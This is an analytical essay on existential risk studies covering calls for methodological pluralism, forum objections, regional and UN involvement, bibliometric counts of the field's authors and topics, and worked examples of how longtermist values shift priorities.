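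The signatories also list the drawbacks. Building such a community takes time and money, and the people with the most influence would have to give some of it up. Members would argue more and take longer to agree on priorities. This last drawback is serious if, as the founders' defenders believe, a small field achieves most by concentrating on a short list of neglected dangers. The signatories consider the drawbacks worth accepting but do not try to estimate their size.

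The signatories do not say how much variety would be enough, who would distribute the support or what should happen when two methods give opposite results. They set no deadline and make no organisation responsible for the changes. Futerman called the vagueness a weakness, but said the text had to be vague for so many people to sign it.

### Why several methods may be safer than one

The main argument for pluralism is that evidence about disasters that have never happened is too sparse to show which method is best, and that a field that relies on one method will miss whatever that method misses.

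A calculation with invented numbers shows how much using a variety of methods could help. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If ten teams all use it and make the same mistake, the chance that the whole field misses the danger is still 20%. If three teams use different methods that each have a 20% chance of missing it, and the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Even if the two extra methods each miss the danger half the time, the chance is only 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%.

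Most of this benefit depends on the methods being independent. If there is a 10% chance that all three teams share a false assumption that hides the danger, the chance of overlooking it cannot fall below 10%, however many methods they add. An anthropologist and a philosopher who learned about existential risk from the same few books may share more blind spots than people would expect from their job titles. Including people who learned about the world in different ways should therefore help more than including people who merely have different degrees.

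Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If three independent methods each wrongly raise an alarm 10% of the time, at least one will do so about 27% of the time, and a small field will have to investigate those alarms.

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) gives a related reason for variety. It models how scientists learn from one another and argues that those who select theories by their apparent success can discard excellent ideas by accident. Keeping a range of theories alive guards against such mistakes. This applies especially to existential risk, where nobody can compare forecasts of extinction with the outcome. But the paper accepts that unlimited pluralism would spread effort too thinly to make progress anywhere, and that its model is too simple to settle how a real field should work.

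The signatories add three more reasons. People who disagree may arrive at ideas that none of them would have had alone. A broad group can build the political coalitions that reducing risk often requires. Since nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right, a field that advises on humanity's future should not be run by the followers of only one.

Different ethical starting points can lead to the same near-term goal. In a statement supporting pluralism, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) describes the work of its research associate Andrea Owe, who values flourishing ecosystems for their own sake. Owe wants humanity to spread living ecosystems across the universe, and preventing a global catastrophe is a step towards that. She shares the founders' concern for distant places and times and their wish to do as much good as possible, but seeks healthy ecosystems rather than happy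 minds. When Owe and her colleagues write together, they sometimes focus on the risk without saying which of these matters most.

This example makes pluralism look easier than it often is, because Owe and the utilitarians want to prevent the same disasters. They would find it much harder to cooperate if they had to decide whether to leave a wild planet as it is or fill it with people.

### The objections on the forum

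Many of the comments under Futerman's post were critical. A commenter called Quinn complained of "applause-lighting", meaning language that everyone can cheer because it rules nothing out. He wanted the signatories to say which neglected approaches deserved another look and which were rightly neglected.

John Halstead, who had criticised Cremer and Kemp's paper two years earlier, made a sharper version of this complaint. If differences are a strength, he argued, the field should recruit homophobes and people who want China to invade Taiwan, since it has few of either. The signatories clearly do not want this. Like everyone before them, they believe that some kinds of diversity help and others hurt, so the useful question is which kinds help.

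Futerman agreed that racists and homophobes should stay out, and that it was hard to decide where to draw the line. He made the problem harder by asking why the field should exclude people who expect God to bring about the apocalypse. But he thought a more varied community could work out the limits better than 18 people could in advance.

Halstead read "differences are a strength" too literally, since few people who use the phrase mean every possible difference. But he was right that a criterion was missing. Leaving it for later is a problem because, until the community agrees on one, the people who already control jobs and grants will decide which approaches count as serious, and the signatories want to reduce those people's influence.

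Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science and leading defender of pluralism, replies to this objection that pluralism concerns "how many places we should have at the table", not whom to invite. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) proposes a way to decide whom to invite, by testing whether an idea is promising enough to deserve more work. Funders would then rank the ideas that pass this threshold. Existential risk researchers would still have to agree on what counts as promising, and Owe and a total utilitarian may disagree about that. But a threshold would exclude some research without limiting the field to one approach.

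Other readers feared that pluralism would lower standards. Halstead read the statement as defending hiring by race, gender or nationality instead of merit, which he considered unfair. Another commenter argued that each extra trait an employer selects for leaves less room to select for mathematical ability or original ideas. He was more willing to support a wider range of ideas, and thought funders should take more risks on unusual ones.

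Futerman denied that the statement called for hiring without regard to merit, though he said some signatories might favour it. He mainly argued that funders' present criteria measure merit badly because people with one view of the subject wrote them. An application that uses ethnography, the close observation of how a group lives and works, may look weak to a reviewer who expects a probability. He suggested that funders could reward new ideas more heavily or hold a lottery among all proposals that pass a minimum standard.

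A lottery among proposals that meet a minimum standard would exclude poor work while preventing one reviewer's taste from deciding every grant. It would also sometimes pass over the best proposal for one that barely qualified, so it makes most sense when reviewers can recognise bad work but cannot reliably rank good work. That is probably true of much research on unprecedented disasters, but less true of studies that others can soon check, such as models of the food trade.

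Futerman also proposed cheaper ways to find talent. Funders could mentor people from underrepresented groups, advertise jobs more widely, or pay for fellowships in developing countries as well as in Cambridge. He cited the Degrees Initiative, which supports research on solar geoengineering in developing countries. He believed it had built the world's largest team on that subject for less than the cost of one Cambridge fellowship programme. The commenter who worried about selection replied that applicants from rich countries have had more training and could often contribute sooner. On this view, the benefits of fellowships in developing countries would mostly come later.

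Halstead also warned that a movement can become more varied internally while making the world less varied. He argued that most organisations that try to do good already concentrate on causes such as climate change and homelessness, so the world would lose a distinctive approach if effective altruism became more like them. The field's history supports this point, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky could pursue an eccentric worry about AI partly because they did not need the approval of a broad research community. Futerman replied that the statement was about a research field that effective altruists could join, not about remaking their movement. This answers the objection only if effective altruists also keep their own institutions and donors.

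According to another commenter, the Cambridge centre's founders had intended it to be pluralist, but some unorthodox groups were much more activist than others and became its public face, even though many of their colleagues disagreed with them or did not care. Quieter unorthodox views then had trouble being heard. If this account is right, admitting a wider range of views is not enough, because the most vocal newcomers may dominate. Futerman accepted the problem and jokingly counted himself among the vocal.

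### What the signatories might study

When Quinn pressed for specifics, Futerman named several research agendas that he thought the field had neglected:

- Researchers could start from vulnerability and exposure, as specialists in ordinary disasters do.
- They could map how failures spread between systems and look for the best places to intervene.
- They could study the organisations that produce the most risk and how to reduce their power to do so.
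- They could use ethnography, or actor-network theory, which traces how people, machines and institutions shape one another.
- They could develop a conservative philosophy of existential risk based on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution.

The last suggestion was a reply to a reader who had asked how the field could attract more conservatives. Someone who thinks each generation holds society in trust for the next has good reasons to fear irreversible change, even without imagining galaxies full of people.

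Liu, Avin and their colleagues had already pursued the first two agendas in 2018. Futerman complained that such work lacked room to develop, though it has since had more. Three of the signatories, Beard, Sandberg and Paul Ingram, helped write Arnscheidt's 2025 framework for systemic risk, but they might well have done so without the statement.

Futerman also claimed that the field would have considered a pause in AI development much sooner if specialists in geoengineering and AI had talked to each other. People who study geoengineering have long argued about whether anyone should develop it at all, and in 2022 a group of scholars called for an international agreement not to use it. Most AI safety researchers at the time were asking how to make AI safe. Nobody can test Futerman's claim, but it is the best example in the exchange of what one discipline might have learned from another. Bill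 Joy had already proposed giving up dangerous technologies in 2000, but too few people in the field were willing to take the idea seriously.

### A second statement

In March 2024 another group published a statement of principles, which CSER (2024) announced on its website. Twenty-seven people signed the statement, including older and more prominent figures in the field, such as Martin Rees, Toby Ord and Jaan Tallinn, as well as Luke Kemp. Only Beard, Ingram and Paul Edwards of Stanford supported both statements.

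The second group was more open about the harm that experts have done. They recalled that eminent academics had wrongly predicted that famines would kill hundreds of millions, and that others had feared humanity's "degeneration". The campaigns that followed harmed people whom the experts considered unfit to decide whether to have children. Futerman had said that some readers criticised the first statement for not condemning eugenics, and this passage comes much closer to condemning it.

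It also helps with a tension that Halstead had found in the reformers' position. He could not see how anyone could want both more democratic control and more respect for peer-reviewed science, because a majority might reject the science. The second group would have scientists use peer review and other methods to identify and measure a threat, and give everyone a say in how society responds. This works well for an asteroid, whose path astronomers can calculate, but less well for advanced AI, where much of the argument is about whether the threat is real and how anyone could measure it.

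### Who else has joined?

A statement about pluralism does not show whether the field has become easier to enter. For *Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, Beard and Levy surveyed and interviewed researchers, operational staff and people who worked for funders. Participants described many kinds of marginalisation, and few researchers felt confident about dealing with the subject. Some asked Beard and Levy to record that they struggled to get funding or had become unwilling to ask certain bodies for it. These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

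The clearest attempt to work in another language is the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which started in February 2023, three months before the workshop, to advise governments in Spanish-speaking countries. It is the organisation Ulloa Ruiz named when she signed the statement. Its early output included four academic articles and four reports, one of them with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters.

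According to its annual account, ORCG led a survey in 2024 of what Latin American countries need to prevent leaks and misuse of pathogens. In a funding appeal, ORCG says its staff also took part in drawing up the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a process with hundreds of participants.

ORCG argues that one language gives it access to many governments that the field has neglected. In its plan, it counts 20 countries and about 680 million people with a common language. That population figure is too high, because the Spanish-speaking countries have closer to 500 million inhabitants, and it seems to include Portuguese-speaking Brazil. The argument still holds, since 500 million people is a very large audience for a small organisation.

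The organisation works on advanced AI, biological risks and threats to food such as nuclear winter. These subjects are already familiar in the field, so it has widened participation more than the range of topics. But familiar topics can raise new questions in a new place. After a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, Argentina might have to decide how much grain to export while its own harvests were falling. A country that imports most of its food would face a different problem.

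*Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Global Challenges Foundation's summary of an ORCG report, relays the report's recommendation that Latin American countries contribute to nuclear disarmament and the elimination of biological weapons. These countries have experience to share, because in 1967 they agreed on a treaty that made Latin America the first populated region to ban nuclear weapons.

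Efforts in Africa and Asia have been smaller or less closely tied to the field. One of GCRI's three fellows for 2024 worked with the institute to build up the field in Africa, and another worked with it on peace and East Asia. The fellowship honours people who have already collaborated with the institute, so it is not mainly a way in for beginners. In Nairobi, the ILINA Program supports African researchers who study risks from advanced AI. Effective altruists have also held conferences in Singapore, Mexico City and Jaipur, though these covered all the movement's causes.

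*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review written for UN bodies, concludes that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks. But its appendix lists a graduate school at Kyoto University and a centre at Peking University among the institutes "mainly dedicated" to studying them. An organiser who believed the main text might start something new in Asia before contacting the people already working there.

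Few of these efforts have a clear record after 2025. Sundaram and Mani listed ORCG as active in May 2025, but it is unclear whether ORCG and the other regional programmes are still operating in 2026.

Open-access books stay available when a grant ends. *The Era of Global Risk*, the 2023 book that Beard and colleagues edited, grew out of the Cambridge centre's research programme. Beard says that many of its chapters began as sessions at a 2020 international conference, which the centre held to connect its work with that of a much wider group. Anyone can read the book free, and its licence lets people copy or adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. A teacher in Lima or Lagos could translate a chapter for a class. However, the book is in English, and free access does not give readers a supervisor, a salary or a say in what the field studies next.

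### Governments and the United Nations

Public bodies have given the field far more visibility than any fellowship could. In December 2022 the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires officials to assess and plan for the largest threats. Sundaram and Mani quote its examples: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies. They note that the reasons for choosing these hazards are unclear.

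RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published the resulting assessment in October 2024. Its researchers examined six hazards, including AI as the new technology, and concluded that the overall risk had grown and would probably continue to grow over the next decade. The hazards were similar to those covered in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book, but Congress defined existential risk as the possibility of human extinction alone, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition.

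The UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024. In it, governments declare that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks", a phrase they do not define, and ask the Secretary-General to prepare for "complex global shocks", which harm many countries and several parts of society at once. Such shocks are closer to systemic risk than to the founders' separate causal chains. An attached declaration commits governments to considering future generations, but neither document is legally binding, and no state has to accept that future people count as much as those now alive.

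The UN's disaster office, UNDRR, and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, went further and commissioned the review by Sundaram and Mani. The review was meant to inform a 2023 briefing on hazards that could escalate into global catastrophe, but the public version did not come out until May 2025. It explains definitions, methods and gaps in international law for officials who mostly deal with smaller disasters.

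Sundaram and Mani, who both work at the Cambridge centre, also helped write the 2023 briefing, together with staff from UNDRR, the Science Council and the Simon Institute, a think tank concerned with the long-term future. Because the field's own researchers helped write it, the briefing's use of their language is good evidence that they have gained access to the UN, but weaker evidence that independent experts examined their ideas and agreed.

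The review also contains errors that a more sceptical reader could have caught. Sundaram and Mani argue that Ord badly underestimated the danger from volcanoes, because he put it at one in 10,000 this century while Mani and a colleague had put it at one in six. But Ord estimated the chance that an eruption would cause an existential catastrophe, whereas one in six is the chance of an eruption about as large as that of Tambora in 1815, which caused famines but came nowhere near destroying humanity. The review also says that the Black Death may have killed more than half of the world's population, a figure that fits some estimates for Europe alone. An official who relied on these numbers could easily spend money on the wrong danger.

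Sundaram and Mani's review, like the American law, drops the posthuman future. They define existential risk as the potential for extinction or an irreversible worldwide collapse of society. They stress weaknesses in society as well as hazards, and complain that governments regulate dangers one at a time. Biological weapons, for example, are covered by a treaty, though it has no system of inspections. Very few institutions are responsible for the weaknesses that would turn a disaster into a collapse.

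Public bodies have therefore mostly adopted the field's list of dangers but dropped its founders' hopes for the future. They have pushed the field's language towards vulnerability and shared shocks, but some of its researchers had moved in that direction before any of these documents appeared. Sundaram and Mani attribute much of the new official interest to the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

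Governments can also act on an extreme risk without adopting the field's theories. After recommendations at the UN in 2013, astronomers and space agencies set up one international network to watch for dangerous asteroids and another to plan how to deflect them. When the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth rose above 1%, the first network alerted governments and organised more observations, which had ruled out a collision by April 2025. This work required telescopes, an alert threshold and a list of contacts, but not agreement on what humanity's future should be.

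## How concentrated the field's authors and topics are

The most thorough count of who works in existential risk studies is by Jehn and colleagues. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text, and found 3,437.

### How the count works

Many of these documents had little to do with the subject, because people also write about the "existential risk" to an industry or a single patient. Jehn and colleagues sorted them using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for more if few other documents cite it.

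Suppose a paper on nuclear winter and a paper on volcanic eruptions have two references in common, Bostrom's 2002 paper and an obscure study of wheat yields. If 200 documents in the collection cite Bostrom, that reference adds 1/200 to the strength of the link between the two papers. If only four cite the wheat study, it adds 1/4, which is 50 times as much. The two papers will probably end up together in a group about food, even though they deal with different disasters.

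A computer program sorted the documents into clusters by these links. The nine authors then read titles and abstracts and threw out the clusters most of them considered irrelevant. They kept 1,105 documents in ten clusters: the field's foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. In a public review of Jehn and colleagues' preprint, an anonymous referee praised the method but said other researchers would be unlikely to get exactly the same clusters, because so much depends on personal judgement.

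About half of the original documents had dropped out earlier because they shared too few references with the main group. Jehn and colleagues looked through these by hand and found many books and some of the best-known criticism of the field, including Cremer and Kemp's paper and Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory*. Cremer and Kemp discuss Bostrom and Ord at length, so their paper probably dropped out because OpenAlex listed its references incorrectly. The clusters therefore underrepresent criticism of the field.

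### Who writes the papers

The clusters grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, an average increase of about 23% a year. There was a dip in 2020, when papers on pandemics increased but the other clusters shrank or stayed the same size. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had turned to Covid-19.

Authors in the United States and Britain, which have about 5% of the world's population, contributed around 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also contributed many, and very few authors came from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Because the two search phrases are English, the search would have missed a report written only in Spanish or Japanese. This makes the American and British share look larger than it is. The error is probably modest for journal articles, since researchers in most countries publish in English to reach an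 international audience, but it could be large for reports to governments.

Software that guessed gender from first names classified about 75% of the authors as men. It must have got some people wrong, and random mistakes make a field look more balanced than it is. If the software mislabels one man in ten and one woman in ten, a field that is 80% male will appear to be 74% male, because there are more men to mislabel.

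Loose uses of the term "existential risk" have a similar effect. Only the clusters on pandemics and biotechnology have nearly equal numbers of men and women, and most of the pandemic papers use the term only to mean that a disease is very dangerous. If, for illustration, these two clusters contained a fifth of all authors and were evenly balanced, the remaining authors would have to be about 81% male to produce an overall figure of 75%. A stricter count of people who really study existential risk would therefore probably find a larger male majority.

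None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. Ten people picked at random from a group that is 75% male would all be men only about 6% of the time. But many of the ten work on food security, where about 85% of authors are men, which would raise the chance to about 20%. Co-authors also tend to appear on such lists together, so the list is fairly weak evidence that women face an extra barrier at the top.

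The two most prolific authors are Seth Baum, who dominates the foundations cluster, and David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Small groups wrote most of the documents in the foundations and food-security clusters. Authorship is spread much more widely in the other clusters.

This concentration only partly supports the complaint that a founding clique runs the field. A few people dominate food security more than any other topic, but it became a cluster only in 2015, and its researchers do the kind of work on vulnerable systems that many reformers want. A few people can also dominate a subject because nobody else has taken it up yet.

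However, counting papers is a poor way to measure influence. A newcomer who publishes a dozen papers on emergency food may still have to define her subject in Bostrom's words. Judging by citations and OpenAlex's relevance scores, Jehn and colleagues name Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković as the most influential researchers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than *Global Catastrophic Risks*, *The Precipice* or his 2002 paper.

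The founders' influence varies between clusters. The documents on AI, climate change and food share many references with the foundations cluster. The smaller clusters share more references with one another than with the foundations cluster, so a specialist in risk management may know Bostrom's definition of existential risk but little else of his work.

### What they write about

AI is the largest topic, with around a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change is a close second. Documents in nearly all the other clusters also discuss AI, at least in part. The field is still broader than AI, since about three quarters of its publications belong to other clusters.

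The topics have also become more varied. From 2000 to 2010, much of the literature was about foundations and governance. Since then the topic clusters have been more equal in size, and the share on governance has steadily fallen. Jehn and colleagues point to a similar spread in research on degrowth, the idea that rich economies should deliberately shrink. This pattern may therefore be normal for a young field that begins with general arguments and moves on to particular problems.

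The gaps in coverage are more striking than the share of research on AI. Nuclear war does not form a cluster, ecosystem collapse and asteroids hardly appear, and the search found nothing that explicitly examined war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. Jehn and colleagues suggest there is little research on asteroids because a large impact is very unlikely in the near future and its effects would resemble those of a supereruption or a nuclear winter, but they find the lack of work on ecosystem collapse surprising.

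Much of the gap on nuclear war comes from the search method. Scientists have studied nuclear war since 1945 without needing Bostrom's vocabulary. The collection did not include Lili Xia and colleagues' 2022 study of famine after a nuclear war. Jehn's search even missed a study he co-wrote on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because the paper used neither phrase. The same problem affects research on extreme climate change and worldwide shocks to the food supply.

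So the count makes the field look narrower than all the research relevant to global catastrophe. It suggests that people who study nuclear war and people who call themselves existential risk researchers seldom use each other's work, a problem for a field that claims to compare all the threats. It does not show that the world neglects nuclear war.

For AI, however, the search missed relevant work. Researchers who work on keeping advanced AI under control often publish on websites such as the Alignment Forum, which OpenAlex does not cover. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found only a small fraction of this research in ordinary academic outlets. Many AI safety papers at conferences also don't mention existential risk. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, or about 360 a year. That is more than twice the yearly total Jehn and colleagues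 found for the whole field of existential risk studies.

AI's share depends heavily on which publications count as part of the field. A quarter of the 150 documents, or about 38, concern AI. If all 360 of those conference papers belonged to the field and none had already been counted, AI would account for about 398 of 510 publications, or 78%. If the field instead included every study of nuclear war, dangerous climate change and pandemics, AI's share would be far smaller. The figure of a quarter is therefore reasonable for academic writing that uses the field's own terms, but unreliable for anything wider. The share may also have changed since 2023, the last full year in the data.

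In the preprint, Jehn and colleagues traced this focus on AI to the field's origins. The second referee disagreed, noting that AI took up one paragraph of Bostrom's 2002 paper and one chapter of the 2008 book, and argued that the focus came later, once people had studied the subject more. In the published version, Jehn and colleagues accept that the 2002 paper mentioned AI only in passing, but add that much of the early work that used the new terms gave AI major attention. A count of papers cannot settle this, because interest could have grown through the founders' influence, progress in AI or both.

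### The interests of the people counting

Luke Kemp, one of the review's nine authors, also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, which the review cites when it calls the lack of women a persistent problem. Jehn works for the Alliance, which studies food security, one of the ten clusters. Several other authors study systemic risk, and the review recommends closer ties with that subject and more research on topics other than AI. These interests could have led them to stress how much AI dominates and how few women and outsiders the field has. For example, they write of the "dominance" of AI, although climate change is close behind.

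Open Philanthropy, which was a major funder of AI safety, paid for the study. It had no obvious reason to want a report that there was too much work on AI, so its funding is unlikely to have biased the findings in that direction. The funding could instead have led the authors to soften their conclusions. They do say that they are not asking for less research on AI, though they could reasonably believe that regardless of who funded the study.

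Neither interest can have much effect on the raw counts, which anyone can check. Either could have more effect on which clusters the authors left out and what advice they drew from the results. A replication by people outside the field would be a useful check on both.

### Two other counts

An earlier count used a much broader search. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024), a chapter first published as an article in 2020, describes a bibliography that volunteers built at the Cambridge centre. The bibliography drew on a search of the database Scopus for nearly 30 terms, including "doomsday", "human extinction" and "collapse of civilization", so a paper could qualify without using either of the field's two main phrases. Volunteers then judged each publication's relevance from its title and abstract, and their decisions also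 trained a program to pick out new papers that were likely to be relevant.

For their UN review, Sundaram and Mani searched Scopus for the same two phrases that Jehn and colleagues used and counted the results without sorting them into clusters.

| Count | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shackelford and colleagues | Scopus, to August 2018, nearly 30 terms | 12,635 publications found; readers screened 10,001, and at least one reader considered 2,313 of them relevant |
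| Jehn and colleagues | OpenAlex, to July 2024, two phrases | 3,437 documents found; 1,105 kept for review |
| Sundaram and Mani | Scopus, to 2024, the same two phrases | 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" |

The totals differ so much partly because people disagree about what belongs to the field. At least two volunteers read each of 5,961 publications in the Cambridge bibliography. Of these, 1,722 seemed relevant to at least one reader, but only 628 seemed relevant to two or more.

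Readers agreed most about biotechnology, more than average about AI and climate change, and no more than average about war and ecosystem failure. Shackelford and colleagues suspected that some risks had come to define the field and warned against marginalising the others. Jehn and colleagues later found that nuclear war and ecosystem collapse were among the topics largely missing, which may partly reflect uncertainty about whether such papers count.

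The earlier bibliography also gives reason to doubt that the field has grown as fast as it appears. The curve that Shackelford and colleagues fitted to their data implies roughly 100 relevant publications in 2010, about ten times as many as Jehn and colleagues have for that year, and rises by only about a third by 2017. The comparison is rough, because Shackelford and colleagues included anything that a single reader approved, and a smooth curve hides yearly variation. But it suggests that some of the fifteenfold growth since 2010 came from researchers adopting the field's terms for work that people were already doing.

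The counts agree on geography. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain contributed to 64.8% of the publications. Authors in South America contributed to 3.4%, those in southern and south-eastern Asia to 3.6%, and those in Africa to 1.1%. The regional shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because a paper with authors in two regions is counted in both.

Agreement between these three counts is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lalitha Sundaram is an author of all three and Kemp of two. However, the counts used different databases and methods, and a shared opinion probably couldn't have changed which countries OpenAlex and Scopus recorded.

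### How unusual is this?

Men are the majority in most of science. Vincent Larivière and colleagues, whom Jehn and colleagues cite, examined more than five million papers published between 2008 and 2012 and found that women accounted for just under 30% of the authorship. In philosophy, where much of the early work on existential risk came from, women hold about a quarter of the posts in leading American departments. At the main AI conferences in 2018, about 18% of authors were women.

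At about 25% women, existential risk studies is slightly more male than science as a whole, similar to philosophy, and less male than AI research. Transhumanism or effective altruism alone is unlikely to explain the imbalance, since the field recruits from disciplines that already had it. But a field can choose to do better than the disciplines it recruits from. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) selects authors partly to balance gender and region. In its latest full set of reports, 33% of authors were women, and 44% were from developing countries or former communist economies.

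The two groups of authors are not fully comparable, because governments nominate candidates to write IPCC reports, while anyone can write a paper on existential risk. Still, the IPCC shows that there are enough qualified people outside rich countries to write about a global danger, at least in a subject as large as climate science.

The field is much more unusual in where its authors live. The United States and Britain together produced about 17% of the world's science and engineering papers in 2022, according to the US National Science Foundation. The foundation divides credit for international papers between countries, which lowers the share, but this cannot explain most of the difference between 17% and 60%. English-language philosophy is a closer parallel. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues found in 2018 that 96% of the editorial board members of its leading journals worked in mainly English-speaking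 countries.

It is harder to tell whether the dominance of a few prolific authors is unusual. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka noticed that the number of authors who publish a given number of papers falls roughly with the square of that number. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. A handful of very productive authors is therefore normal. To show that this field is more concentrated than others, one would have to compare all its authors, not just the top ten, with Lotka's pattern, cluster by cluster.

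The most useful comparison for the field's topics is with the United Nations. Jehn and colleagues cite a study by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who searched the UN's digital library for mentions of dangers that could end humanity and found that 69% were about nuclear war. By that measure, the UN has concentrated far more on nuclear war than existential risk researchers have on AI, and their literature barely covers nuclear war.

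## Whether the field's priorities depend on its founders' values

Defenders of existential risk studies say that the founders' unusual values make little difference to the field's priorities, because almost any ethic condemns human extinction. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian can all want to stop an engineered plague. Critics reply that this agreement doesn't settle the hard decisions, including which risks to tackle first, how much to give up for a small improvement in the odds of survival, and what governments may do to their citizens to reduce the risks. Diplomats who put nuclear war first and researchers who put advanced AI first may disagree about the facts, or about what makes a disaster bad.

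Both sides can be right, because the defenders address whether extinction is bad, while the critics address how it compares with everything else. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons, such as duties to other generations, to worry about extinction. They deny that these reasons lead to strong longtermism, or that everyone who cares about the future will want the same policies.

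A few philosophers reject even the field's starting point, that human extinction would be very bad. Greaves and Tarsney make this assumption in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* but list several writers who disagree. One is David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence always harms a person. He would welcome a gradual extinction in which people stopped having children, but not extinction by plague.

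### Two ways to save 80 million lives

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on values. A government can afford only one of two programmes. Option A cuts one percentage point from the chance of human extinction. Option B cuts ten percentage points from the chance of a disaster that would kill a tenth of the world's 8 billion people.

If A lowers the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point and B lowers the risk of a disaster that would kill 800 million people by 10 points, each saves an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Someone who counts only those people will be indifferent between A and B. Someone who also counts the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's cautious estimate will value A at about 10¹⁴ lives, because extinction would prevent all of them. B is still worth only 80 million, provided humanity recovers fully from the smaller disaster, so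 A is about 1.25 million times better on this view.

Counting future lives only breaks a tie if both programmes cost the same, but it matters far more when the costs differ. If A cost a thousand times as much as B, someone who counted only the living would choose B, while someone who counted all 10¹⁶ future lives would still choose A.

The forum commenter thought that people with modest hopes would often share the founders' priorities. The commenter had in mind someone who wants 8 billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for another 100,000 years, and who gives future people 1% of the weight of present ones. That future contains 8 trillion lives of a hundred years, which count for her as 80 billion. With the 8 billion people alive today, the total is 88 billion. A is worth 1% of that, or 880 million lives, which is 11 times as much as B. She therefore agrees with Bostrom only if A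 costs less than 11 times as much as B, so the commenter is right about cheap measures but wrong about very expensive ones.

The comparison also changes if there is some chance that civilisation never recovers from the smaller disaster and humanity loses nearly all of its future. B then protects future lives too.

| Chance that the smaller disaster permanently ruins the future | Value of B, counting 10¹⁶ future lives | How many times better A is |
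|---|---|---|
| None | 80 million | 1,250,000 |
| One in a million | about 1.1 billion | about 93,000 |
| One in 10,000 | about 100 billion | about 1,000 |
| One in 100 | about 10 trillion | about 10 |
| One in 10 | about 100 trillion | about 1 |

One in ten seems much too high for a disaster of this size, since the Black Death killed a larger share of humanity and the survivors' descendants rebuilt. But a handful of recoveries is too little evidence to tell whether the chance is one in 100 or one in a million. Two longtermists with identical values could therefore disagree by a factor of more than nine thousand about how much better A is. Some of the apparently ethical dispute between the founders' supporters and researchers of systemic risk may be about this number.

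### How long the future is likely to last

The 10¹⁶ lives are also a forecast. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing a risk is less valuable when the risk is high and lasting, and this greatly changes how the two options compare. If the risk is one in six every century and 8 billion people live in each of the five or so centuries to come, the future holds 40 billion lives. A then saves 1% of 48 billion people, present and future, which is 480 million lives, or six times as many as B. With a constant risk of one in a thousand per century, A is a thousand times better. On these assumptions, if the risk is one in N every century, A is worth N times as much as B.

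Longtermists can restore the enormous gap between A and B by forecasting that the risk will soon fall and stay low, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils hypothesis". If the risk is one in six in this century and the next, and one in a million after that, A is more than 800,000 times better than B. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks good support. Whether or not he is right, changing the forecast for distant centuries raises the ratio from six to more than 800,000, even if everyone's values stay the same.

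A high and lasting existential risk brings different ethical views closer together because it makes extinction a serious danger to people now alive and shortens the future that longtermists hope to protect. Thorstad adds that it reduces the need for controversial ways of discounting future lives. Some philosophers adopted these to avoid demands for unlimited sacrifice, but a short expected future may already make those demands much smaller.

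### Measures that need no longtermism

Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, accepts that the far future matters enormously but asks how often anyone needs to mention it. He expects the argument to fail to persuade many people. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved 20 years later at 25% a year, and lives saved a century later at 8% a year. At those rates, one life saved today counts for as much as 87 lives saved in 20 years, or about 2,200 saved in 100 years.

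Baum gives two other arguments for preventing catastrophes. First, nearly all the catastrophes on his list could happen soon, so preventing them protects people alive today. The exceptions are events such as the slow warming of the Sun. Second, many precautions have other benefits, so a town council could support them without a view on extinction. Better insulation saves money while cutting emissions, public health systems deal with small outbreaks as well as large ones, and food stockpiles help after an ordinary disaster.

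Other measures require such large sacrifices that Baum thinks only the far future might justify them. His examples include giving up a promising technology, immediate nuclear disarmament if it led to more small wars, permanently blockading islands against disease, and drilling around supervolcanoes to draw off their heat. He concludes that people could reduce a large part of the total risk, "probably a large majority", without appealing to the far future. He bases this on a survey of the measures rather than a calculation of their effects, and calls for quantitative research to check it.

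Where Baum's dividing line falls also depends on the size of the risk. Five years after he wrote, New Zealand closed its borders to keep out Covid-19, mainly to protect its current residents. Giving up a technology that might cure diseases seems excessive if it has a one in a million chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. At one chance in ten, the expected deaths rise to 800 million, and people would want the technology stopped even without considering future generations.

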